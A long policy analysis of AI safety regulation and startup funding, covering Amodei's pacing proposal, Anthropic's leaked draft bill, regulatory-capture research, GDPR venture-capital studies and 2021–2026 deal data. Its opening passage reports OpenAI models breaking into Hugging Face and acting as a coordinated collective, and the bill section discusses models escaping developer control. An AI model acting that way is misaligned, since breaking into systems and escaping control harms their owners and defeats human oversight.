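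### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow the rate at which models become more capable. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

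He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with rival governments, including China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

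Sacks replied the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He said Anthropic and OpenAI already set the pace and could slow down whenever they liked, and told them to stop pretending they needed an exemption from competition law to "form a cartel". He also thought they had ordinary business reasons to slow down, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could expose them to huge lawsuits.

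The economics of raising rivals' costs partly supports this objection. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but a rule that slows every company lets the leaders keep their lead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic of cartels would worry about. But a race in which no company can slow down alone without falling behind is also a standard reason for regulation, so the need for coordination does not show that the danger is invented.

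OpenAI's position weakens the case for the antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the embedded evaluators but said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption. The same article reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned that a handful of companies must not control frontier AI.

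Supporters of regulation thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted criminal penalties for developers and a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). His colleague Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could switch off its models.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law, including outside tests and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was a small version of what Sacks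 had told him to do, and Anthropic lost time that its competitors did not.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, between the two essays, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. It would have required frontier developers to write safety frameworks, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and give independent evaluators access. Companies could choose and pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Most of the anger was about two other parts of the bill.

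Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department stop a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt the model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

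The other part was preemption. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic had lobbied against preemption in 2025, which angered the White House, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025). In June 2026 it had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*).

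The harshest critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill were people who want strict regulation. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected their reactions. Calvin thought the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law, because it appeared to stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model and then made it very hard for the federal government to suspend one. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said the draft failed the test for preemption that Anthropic itself had set in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was milder, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. He also objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

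In a statement reprinted by thezvi, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legal language at the request of congressional offices and left out newer ideas. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended giving judges a role as protection against abuse. He pointed out that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model and required developers to report any model that escaped and reached outside systems.

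His weakest answer was about how large the danger had to be. He said Anthropic had taken the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California law. But California uses them to determine which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, while the draft used them to determine when the government could stop a model. A high threshold protects the developer much more in the second case. The Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei had called a reason to slow the whole industry, did too little damage to meet the threshold, although a court might have found that the same model posed a larger imminent risk.

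Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary government action. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that someone who cared about safety might want to limit emergency powers for this reason. The draft is still the best evidence that Anthropic's lobbying serves its own interests, but it supports a different charge from the one Sacks made. It would have limited what governments could do to Anthropic, placed no direct duties on ordinary startups, and replaced several sets of state rules with one.

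In his November essay, Amodei moved away from the draft. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Bullock liked the essay but said Anthropic now had to be judged by its actions, since it had so far supported only one federal bill and that bill contained none of these ideas. He suggested writing the law Amodei described and asking Anthropic whether it would support it. That would be a fair test, and the company has plenty of means to help. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

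### Funding ties between investors and advocates

Sacks also said that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erick Erickson tried to document such ties in a September column in Townhall. He wrote that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, directs donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that this fund supports groups run by the first three people to spread Coxon's resignation post. Coxon had received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor. Erickson wrote that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy.

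Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. The column contains at least one error. It says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part. It also argues that under a federal approval process Anthropic would "clear the threshold" and startups would not. The threshold usually works the opposite way, because companies below it do not need approval.

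The financial ties still matter, because an investor who owned 1% of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would gain about $97 million if a law raised the company's value by 1%. Advocacy groups that take such an investor's money should disclose it when they lobby. An evaluator that shares funders with the company it checks has a conflict of interest even if its work is honest. The evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill would have had a more direct conflict, because the company could have paid them itself.

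Shared donors do not show that Anthropic directs the campaigners, or that the donors give in order to profit. Tallinn co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed, so his concern came before his investment. If the donations were meant to buy support for Anthropic, they bought little, judging by the movement's reaction to the draft bill. Grants that required a group to support Anthropic's proposals, or groups that changed their position after receiving money, would be better evidence of capture, but Erickson's column gives no examples of either.

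### Capture that leaves the rules weak

Sacks fears that AI companies will get too much regulation passed, while many researchers who study regulatory capture in AI policy worry that the companies will get too little. In their paper on public comments to regulators, Tran and colleagues cite two works on how AI companies influence policy.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The experts mainly worried about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. These are expert opinions, not measurements of how often companies succeed. A safety warning would also work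 by setting the agenda, so a company could use warnings to steer legislators towards the rules it finds easiest to comply with.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety techniques to influence the law as well as to reduce harm. If a developer publishes the results of its own evaluations, legislators may accept those evaluations as the standard instead of writing their own. *AI Safety* (2024) finds that the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, but that by December 2023 the wording had moved towards the safety of AI systems. The paper argues that this made the harm people suffer from opaque software a lower priority. However, changes in wording are weak evidence of changes in enforcement.

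The American record gives this critique some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that modest state bills close to existing industry practice had become law by June 2026, while the strictest ones had failed. But legislators may simply have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. The Illinois bill that OpenAI initially supported is a clearer example of safety language weakening oversight, because it offered developers a liability shield in return for publishing safety documents.

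## How regulation can reduce or raise startup investment

A safety law can harm startups only if it changes what founders and investors do, regardless of what any company hopes to gain from it.

### The investor's decision

An investor who needs a certain return will fund a startup if

p(1 − q)X / (1 + r)^T ≥ I + C

The left side is what the investor expects to get back, in today's money. Here p is the chance that the business succeeds, q is the chance that a law ends it anyway, X is the payoff from a success, r is the yearly return the investor requires, and T is the number of years before the investor can sell. On the right, I is the investment and C is the cost of complying with the law, treated as a single payment at the start.

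A hypothetical startup has a 5% chance of a $400 million payoff in eight years. An investor who wants a 20% annual return is considering putting in $4 million. If no law threatens the business, the expected payoff is $20 million, which is worth about $4.65 million today at that rate of return. This is about $0.65 million more than the investment, so the investor goes ahead. The table shows how much each number can change, with the others held constant, before the investor would turn down the deal.

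| Effect of a law | The deal fails if |
|---|---|
| Compliance cost (C) | it exceeds $0.65 million |
| Chance that the law ends the business (q) | it exceeds 14% |
| Delay before the investor can sell (T) | it exceeds about ten months |
| Return the investor requires (r) | it rises above 22.3% |
| Payoff from a success (X) | it falls below $344 million |

An upfront cost of $0.65 million is equivalent to about $170,000 a year for eight years, roughly the cost of one well-paid employee. But this deal was only just worth making before that cost. If the possible payoff were $800 million, the startup could absorb more than $5 million in compliance costs. The number of deals a law prevents therefore depends on how many are similarly marginal.

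A law can also make a startup worth investing in. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that the state will ban the startup's product. The left side falls to $3.72 million, and the investor declines to invest. Legislators then pass a moderate law that costs the startup $0.2 million but lowers the investor's estimate of the chance of a ban to 5%. The left side rises to $4.42 million and the right side to $4.2 million, so the investor funds the startup.

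The hypothetical deal would fail even without any law if the chance of success were 4.3% instead of 5%, and real investors cannot estimate a young company's prospects that precisely. Small legal costs may therefore matter less in practice than in the formula, while a law that might end the business is harder to ignore.

### How economists separate a law from everything else

Startup investment rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after a law takes effect does not by itself show that the law caused it. To estimate a law's effect, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the law affects with the change over the same period in a similar group it does not affect.

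Suppose Europe and America each have 100 startup deals a month. After Europe introduces a law, it has 90 deals a month and America has 110. If Europe would otherwise have grown as America did, it would have had 110 deals, so the law reduced its deals by 20, or 18%, although its own total fell by only 10.

This calculation assumes that deals in Europe and America would have followed the same trend without the law, and that nothing else affected only one place at the same time. It also assumes that the law did not affect American deals. If America's ten extra deals moved there from Europe because of the law, America would have stayed at 100 without it, and the true loss is 10%. Researchers can check only whether the trends matched before the law.

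### Europe's data protection law

The most detailed evidence on technology regulation and venture capital concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and use personal data. The European Union adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Startups could not be sure what counted as compliance because courts had not yet interpreted the rules, and because the big platforms many startups relied on announced their own plans only around when enforcement began.

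Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European and American startups using 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. They found that GDPR reduced the number of weekly deals in Europe by 17.6% and the size of the average deal by 39.6%. These estimates use only about four months of data from after enforcement began. They also estimated that young companies lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs, a range too wide to be much use in weighing the law's economic harm.

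They later extended the data to January 2014 through April 2019, and the estimated fall in monthly deals grew to 26.1%. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports larger falls for startups that depend heavily on data (about 31%) and for early-stage deals (34%). Investment in companies that sell to consumers had already dropped after the EU adopted the law, well before anyone had to comply, which supports the idea that investors react to laws in advance.

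First funding rounds matter most to new companies. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), a follow-up with data to the end of 2019, found that these rounds fell by 17.8%. They fell by 22.7% for companies that sell to consumers and by 12.4% for those that sell to businesses. Foreign investors pulled back from new European companies more than twice as much as domestic investors did.

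Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied this retreat by foreign investors with 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. In simplified form, their model is:

expected deals = exp(place effect + month effect + β × Europe after May 2018)

The place effect accounts for lasting differences between places such as France and Texas, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all places at the same time. The researchers also adjusted for local economic conditions such as unemployment. The difference-in-differences estimate is β. For deals led by investors from across the Atlantic, β was −0.231. Since exp(−0.231) is about 0.79, the number of American-led deals in Europe fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. The total amount invested in such deals fell by 13%.

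The number of deals led by European investors fell by 13%, a result the paper's table marks as significant at the 10% level. The paper's introduction and NBER's short summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), both call it statistically insignificant. The result is weak evidence of a fall, and it does not show that European investors carried on as before.

American investors' deals in Europe were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but the gap had narrowed to about 15% by the end of 2019. American investors had adapted partly by joining deals led by Europeans, who knew the local rules better. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no significant effect between the law's adoption and its enforcement, so the evidence that investors react before a law is enforced is mixed.

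### Objections to the GDPR estimates

The researchers acknowledged in 2018 that they could not tell whether the money missing from Europe had gone to American startups instead, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. If it had, their method would overstate Europe's loss, as in the example of the ten deals.

Percentages from this method are also easy to misread. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* opens with a 36% drop in investment, but the drop is relative to startups in America and elsewhere, so part of it could come from growth outside Europe. A chart in NBER's summary shows American investors' monthly deals at home rising from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect, while their monthly deals in Europe fell from about 80 to 50.

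The 21% estimate also uses an unusual comparison, between American-led deals in Europe and European-led deals in America, which could have diverged for reasons unrelated to privacy. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing deals in the two places that involved only American investors, and still found a fall of about 19%. Brexit is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because they counted Britain as part of the EU and American investors had other reasons to hesitate about British startups in 2018 and 2019.

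Jia and Wagman received support from the Data Catalyst Institute, which promoted their earlier findings as relevant to American privacy laws, according to PR Newswire's *Analysis GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*. This funding is a reason to want confirmation from researchers without that connection, though it does not make the results wrong. In a version of the 2025 paper revised since June of that year under the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) emphasise that American investors led fewer deals and less often invested alone.

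Even with these problems, the results are hard to explain fully without some effect from the law. The trends matched before 2016 and separated around the date of enforcement, and the gap was widest for the companies most exposed to the rules. American-led deals fell by about 25% for European startups that rely on data and by about 15% for others, a difference that Brexit alone would not obviously produce.

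### AI startups after the EU proposed its AI Act

The closest evidence on AI comes from a student thesis completed in Milan in December 2025. It compares AI startup formation in the EU and the United States before and after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, using records of more than 55,000 AI startups founded from 2005 to 2023. The number of new AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States, and the result held in several alternative versions of the analysis. GDPR had only a slight, temporary effect on AI startup formation.

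The EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, so no company in the data had to obey it. If the thesis is right, founders responded to the prospect of a law, which is what critics of American state bills say is happening now.

But the period after April 2021 is difficult to study. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the boom that followed centred on American companies. Europe also had an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine. Either could have widened the gap between the EU and the United States even without the AI Act, and comparing trends before 2021 cannot rule them out. Examiners assess a thesis mainly to decide whether a student has earned a degree, and they seldom rebuild the data or rerun the analysis. The thesis is a good reason for experienced economists to study the question, but it should not carry much weight until somebody has replicated it.

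The proposed AI Act also covered far more than frontier models. It included hiring, lending and education software, which small companies often make, so it was closer to Colorado's original law than to SB 53.

### When a regulator makes investment easier

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened a "regulatory sandbox" for new financial companies in the mid-2010s. A company in the sandbox can test its product on a limited number of customers for six months, while a case officer guides it through the rules. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the sandbox helped companies raise money.

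The study compared companies that had entered the regulator's program with companies that would be admitted later. After entry, companies raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000 for an average-sized deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from 6.1%. A second comparison, with 158 similar companies that never entered, gave almost the same result. The effect was strongest in the first year and disappeared after about two.

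The researchers think the sandbox worked partly by reducing legal uncertainty. Investors hesitate to fund a product that regulators might later shut down, a risk that belongs in q. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from entering, as expected if the case officer's advice was part of the benefit. The share of foreign investors also rose. This fits the GDPR findings, since distant investors know the least about local rules and have the most to gain from official guidance.

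The main comparison includes only 56 companies. The regulator chose companies it considered innovative, so some might have attracted investors anyway, although comparing early entrants with later ones reduces that problem. The 15% figure is less reliable than the increase in the chance of raising money. Companies raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers had to add one to every amount before taking logarithms. The percentage therefore depends partly on whether they counted in dollars or millions of dollars.

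A sandbox also differs from a new set of duties, because the companies in the study already worked in a heavily regulated industry and the regulator made its rules easier to deal with. The study therefore supports including help for companies in a law, but it does not show that the law itself attracts investment. According to Engine, Texas adopted an AI sandbox in 2025 and Connecticut included one in its 2026 AI law. Engine calls such measures the most startup-friendly of the session.

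*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Abiri, argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. It cites a review of environmental regulation, which found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. The review is a reason to doubt that regulation always drives business away. But small effects on established manufacturers are weak evidence of how regulation affects a startup with ten employees, and the GDPR results are a direct counterexample to Abiri's general claim.

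### French companies that stop at 49 employees

French regulation provides evidence on how strongly an exemption for small companies can discourage growth. A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how this threshold affected patents among 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007.

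Larger companies were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with one dropped sharply just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for a company's exports rose for reasons outside its control, the company usually patented more about two years later. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow large enough for the rules to apply. The researchers estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%.

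The entire loss was in minor improvements. Companies just below the 50-employee threshold were no less likely to produce radical inventions, probably because a company that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees cares less about the cost of crossing it. Venture capitalists look for such companies. In the hypothetical deal, a 2.6% cut in the payoff would reduce its value today from $4.65 million to $4.53 million, still enough to justify investing $4 million.

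The French results are a better guide to rules with a low threshold. Colorado's 2024 law exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025). If Colorado had kept that law, some local software companies might have had the same reason as French ones to stay small. A frontier law's $500 million revenue threshold is too high to affect most companies' hiring.

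### The missing study of American state laws

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the effect of US state AI laws on startup funding. Researchers have mostly studied the bills themselves. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) classified 61.7% of state AI bills as regulatory and about a quarter as purely procedural, such as those that set up a task force. Denford and colleagues examined why some states introduce more bills than others.

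Difference-in-differences can estimate the effects of some state AI laws. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses it to test whether election candidates use less AI-generated material once their state regulates it. Each candidate runs under one state's law, so the comparison is fairly clean.

It is hard to tell from a startup's location whether a state's AI law affects it. A company in Texas that sells a chatbot to Californians has to follow California's chatbot law, while a company in San Francisco that makes accounting software does not. Comparing investment in Californian and Texan startups would therefore miss much of the law's effect. Researchers could instead compare investment in companion chatbot companies and other AI companies before and after the laws of 2025 and 2026. They would still have to separate the effect of the laws from that of the lawsuits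 over teenagers' deaths, which probably frightened investors too.

### What startups and investors say

Without a study, the case that state laws harm startups depends heavily on what startups say. Kara Lowe, who runs the KC Tech Council, a Kansas City business group, told S&P Global that chief executives found it hard to innovate without knowing what the rules would be. She said smaller companies were already feeling an economic effect, but the company she named as having to devote staff to compliance was Garmin, which is not a startup. Morgan Stevens of The App Association warned that 50 sets of rules would require extensive work even if some states were lenient, but wrote that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

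Engine says the main problem for startups is inconsistency between states, but it also objects to particular laws. Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies, which could expose a small company to legal bills even if it wins. By Engine's account, a new Tennessee law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, allows damages of $150,000, and lets courts order a company to shut a model down. If prosecutors applied that law broadly, it could raise q for a whole class of products, and spending more on lawyers would not bring q back down.

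Engine offers less evidence for its case against the frontier laws. It argues that rules written for the largest models still affect startups that build on them, but gives no cost estimate or example. In 2025 its policy experts told S&P Global that the audit and transparency requirements in New York's RAISE Act would make it harder for startups to build AI products. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) explains that the law Governor Hochul signed places its main duties on large developers.

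Surveys have a similar weakness. Cornelli and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of more than 750 financial technology companies in which only 4% saw no regulatory barriers to innovation and almost half said regulation was too tight. Companies rarely ask for more rules, and they risk nothing by complaining in a survey. Such answers show that regulation is unpopular with the companies it covers, but not how many of them lost funding because of it.

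Investors should be the best witnesses because they know which deals they turned down, but they are also parties to the dispute. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign to persuade Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). An investor could make a much stronger case by naming deals that fell through and the law responsible, with documents from the time, but none of the statements quoted here does so.

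### Applying the evidence to laws that exempt startups

The GDPR percentages do not carry over directly to SB 53 or its equivalents in New York and Illinois. GDPR applies even to small companies if they handle Europeans' personal data, while a startup below the frontier thresholds has no duties under the AI laws and so no direct compliance costs. Jia, Jin and Wagman warned in 2021 against generalising their findings to other laws, even California's privacy law, which lets companies collect data unless the customer objects.

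If model developers pass on their compliance costs, exempt startups will pay slightly more. The $2 million yearly cost from the earlier example would raise prices by 0.4% at a developer with $500 million in revenue, so a startup that spends $1 million a year on the model would pay an extra $4,000. If the developer had $50 billion in revenue, the startup would pay an extra $40. Both amounts are far too small to stop the hypothetical deal.

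Regulating one level of an industry can also affect profits at another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model of one AI developer and two companies that adapt the developer's AI for their own customers. Policies that made the two companies compete harder on quality raised the developer's profit and lowered theirs, while policies that made them compete on price could do the reverse. The paper does not model safety laws, but its results suggest that a rule may also affect companies it does not name.

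Investors may also fear that legislators will lower the thresholds later. If a possible future law would cost the hypothetical startup $2 million, the investor would reject the deal only if they put the chance of that law at about one in three or higher. Because the cost would come years later, the chance would have to be higher still.

The GDPR evidence is much more relevant to chatbot laws. These laws apply to small companies, mostly concern consumer products, and leave difficult questions unresolved, such as how to establish a user's age. European startups with similar exposure lost the most investment. The size of the effect could still be quite different, because the largest European losses came from foreign investors, and an American venture capitalist probably understands Oregon's legal system better than Hungary's.

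GDPR also suggests that a single national rulebook may not be enough to help startups. It was one law for the whole EU, although each country enforced it separately, and investment still fell. A uniform law can be expensive to comply with if it is demanding or unclear. If Congress replaced fifty sets of chatbot rules with one that resembled the strictest of them, small companies could end up worse off.

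Lost investment does not always harm society. If a law discourages investors from funding a companion app that flatters children and encourages them to keep secrets from their parents, it has done what its supporters wanted. A researcher who counted only deals would record the lost funding as damage to the startup ecosystem.

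## What investors did while warnings and bills increased

If safety warnings and state bills had badly damaged American startups, the funding figures should show some trace of it. These figures cannot replace the missing causal study, but they can rule out a collapse and narrow down where a smaller loss might have occurred.

### Money and deals since 2021

The data company PitchBook and the investors' trade group, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), count US deals every quarter. The table uses their *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). The report's total for the first half of 2026 includes an estimate of deals PitchBook had not yet found, but its AI count does not.

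| Period | Deal value, all sectors | Deal count, all sectors | Deal value, AI | Deal count, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6 billion | 19,699 | $121.2 billion | 5,248 |
| 2022 | $236.6 billion | 18,303 | $84.1 billion | 5,220 |
| 2023 | $166.2 billion | 15,475 | $70.6 billion | 4,965 |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | 15,407 | $115.8 billion | 5,840 |
| 2025 | $319.2 billion | 16,348 | $209.0 billion | 6,827 |
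| First half of 2026 | $412.7 billion | 9,646 | $355.9 billion | 3,258 |

Deal value nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while deal count rose by only 6%. NVCA (2026) put deal value for the first nine months of 2026 at $515.8 billion, about 44% above the record for any full year. The *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) estimated 4,208 deals in the third quarter of 2025, which ended the day after Newsom signed SB 53. NVCA (2026) estimated 5,012 deals in the same quarter of 2026, an increase of 19%.

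The number of deals worldwide fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted 43,500, down from almost 59,000 at the peak, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026). Deal value rose 28% that year, to $510 billion.

Two other companies that track venture capital, Crunchbase and CB Insights, agree that 2026 has been a record year for the amount invested. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Crunchbase counted $679 billion worldwide in the first three quarters. The third quarter was the slowest of the three at $159 billion, but 53% above the same quarter of 2025. CB Insights counted $698.3 billion over the same nine months, but found that the number of deals fell 18%, to about 23,500. The number of AI deals fell 21%, to 8,200, while their value grew to 2.8 times the previous year's, according to Kommersant's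 *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

### Why the counts differ

CB Insights and Crunchbase, which both track venture investment, define a venture deal differently. CB Insights' list for the third quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club. Its total is $187.2 billion, 18% more than Crunchbase's, but both totals grew 53% from a year earlier. The growth rates may be more reliable than the totals, since a tracker with a broad definition usually applies it in both years.

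Data providers also learn of small deals late. In April 2026, NVCA (2026) reported 15,352 US deals for 2025, and by the middle of the year PitchBook estimated 16,348. Comparing recent figures with older, more complete ones can therefore make the number of deals appear to fall when it has not. This may explain some of the drop that CB Insights found.

The choice of stages matters even more. The investment firm DataTribe used PitchBook's data but counted only US rounds from seed to Series E. It found about 4,700 deals in the first nine months of 2026, little more than half the number in the same period of 2021, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). DataTribe's count has risen every year since its low in 2024. PitchBook and NVCA's own estimates for the same nine months total about 14,700 deals, close to the pace of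 2021.

The gap is probably due to the thousands of small investments with no series label, such as those from individual investors, and to PitchBook's allowance for unreported deals. DataTribe's narrower count is a better guide to conventional fundraising, but late reporting probably makes 2026 look somewhat worse than it was. Late reporting would also make the rise since 2024 look smaller, so it cannot explain that rise.

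DataTribe's funding total also differs, at $187.25 billion. It excludes Anthropic's very large 2026 rounds because the company had already reached Series F by September 2025. Even without them, the total is slightly higher than in the same period of 2021.

### What the typical startup sees

According to Crunchbase, 27 companies raised about a third of the world's venture money in the third quarter, an average of roughly $2 billion each. The other 6,000 or so startups averaged about $18 million, and rounds of several hundred million dollars inflate even that figure. Funding was more concentrated in the first quarter, when five companies raised $195.6 billion of the $267.2 billion invested in the United States, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

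Very large deals affect the median, the middle value when all deals are ranked by size, less than they affect the average. In CB Insights' data, the average deal more than doubled, from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, but the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million.

Even the median may make the market look stronger than it is. Dividing CB Insights' total funding by its average deal size gives about 14,000 deals, so CB Insights evidently does not know the size of the other 9,500. In PitchBook and NVCA's midyear report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan says that companies often keep terms secret when their valuation has stayed flat or fallen, or when investors have demanded protection against losses. The missing deals are therefore likely to be worse than those in the statistics.

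Shares of the total can mislead in the other direction, making funding for ordinary startups look worse than it is. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that rounds under $100 million received only 12.5% of the money, down from 43.8% in 2024. But these smaller rounds raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025, and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, so their annual pace has hardly changed. Their share shrank because larger rounds raised so much more.

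### Looking for the damage

State AI laws should hurt AI companies more than others, so one test of Sacks's claim is to compare the two groups. From 2022 to 2025, the number of US AI deals rose by 31%, while deals in all other sectors fell by roughly 27%. PitchBook (2025) described nearly every other sector as stagnant or shrinking. If Sacks's claim were right, we would expect the opposite. But the comparison is crude, because AI had an extraordinary boom in those years and software companies raising money now have a strong incentive to call themselves AI companies.

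The 2026 figures are a little better for his side. AI's share of US deals stopped growing. It was 43.3% in 2025 and 43.2% in the first half of 2026. CB Insights' worldwide figures imply that deals outside AI fell by about 16%, while AI deals fell by 21%. If American state laws had caused the fall, though, it should be mainly in the United States. The National Law Review's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) reports that deal count dropped by at least 10% in every major market in the second quarter, including China, India and Japan.

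Any effect of AI bills on investment may be clearest among the youngest companies, which can least afford lawyers and whose funding European privacy law seems to have hit hardest. The number of US companies raising venture capital for the first time fell from 5,722 in 2021 to 4,679 in 2024, then recovered to a pace of 5,539 in 2025, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) found that deal counts rose at every stage in 2025, the same year state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills.

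PitchBook and NVCA estimate 5,674 first financings in the first half of 2026, which would put the year far above any other. First financings would then make up 59% of all deals, about twice their share in 2021. Such a large and rapid change may be partly due to how PitchBook estimates missing deals. DataTribe's more modest finding, that seed deals reached their highest level in about three years, is easier to believe.

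Startups have more trouble raising a Series A after their seed round. DataTribe found that the number of Series A rounds has been roughly flat since early 2025, so more seed-funded companies are competing for about the same number of rounds. A few years ago a startup needed about $1 million in yearly subscription revenue to raise a Series A, and DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong candidate closer to $3 million. A law could make raising a Series A even harder, because a company's legal duties often begin when it gets customers. But investors who ask for three times the revenue mainly want proof of demand, which has little to do with compliance.

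The most direct test should be to compare California's, New York's and Colorado's shares of startup deals before and after their laws, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. The regional figures for the second quarter of 2026 suggest it would be hard to interpret.

| Area | Deals | Value | Share of US deals | Share of US value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 761 | $98.6 billion | 21% | 69% |
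| New York City | 523 | $11.7 billion | 14% | 8% |
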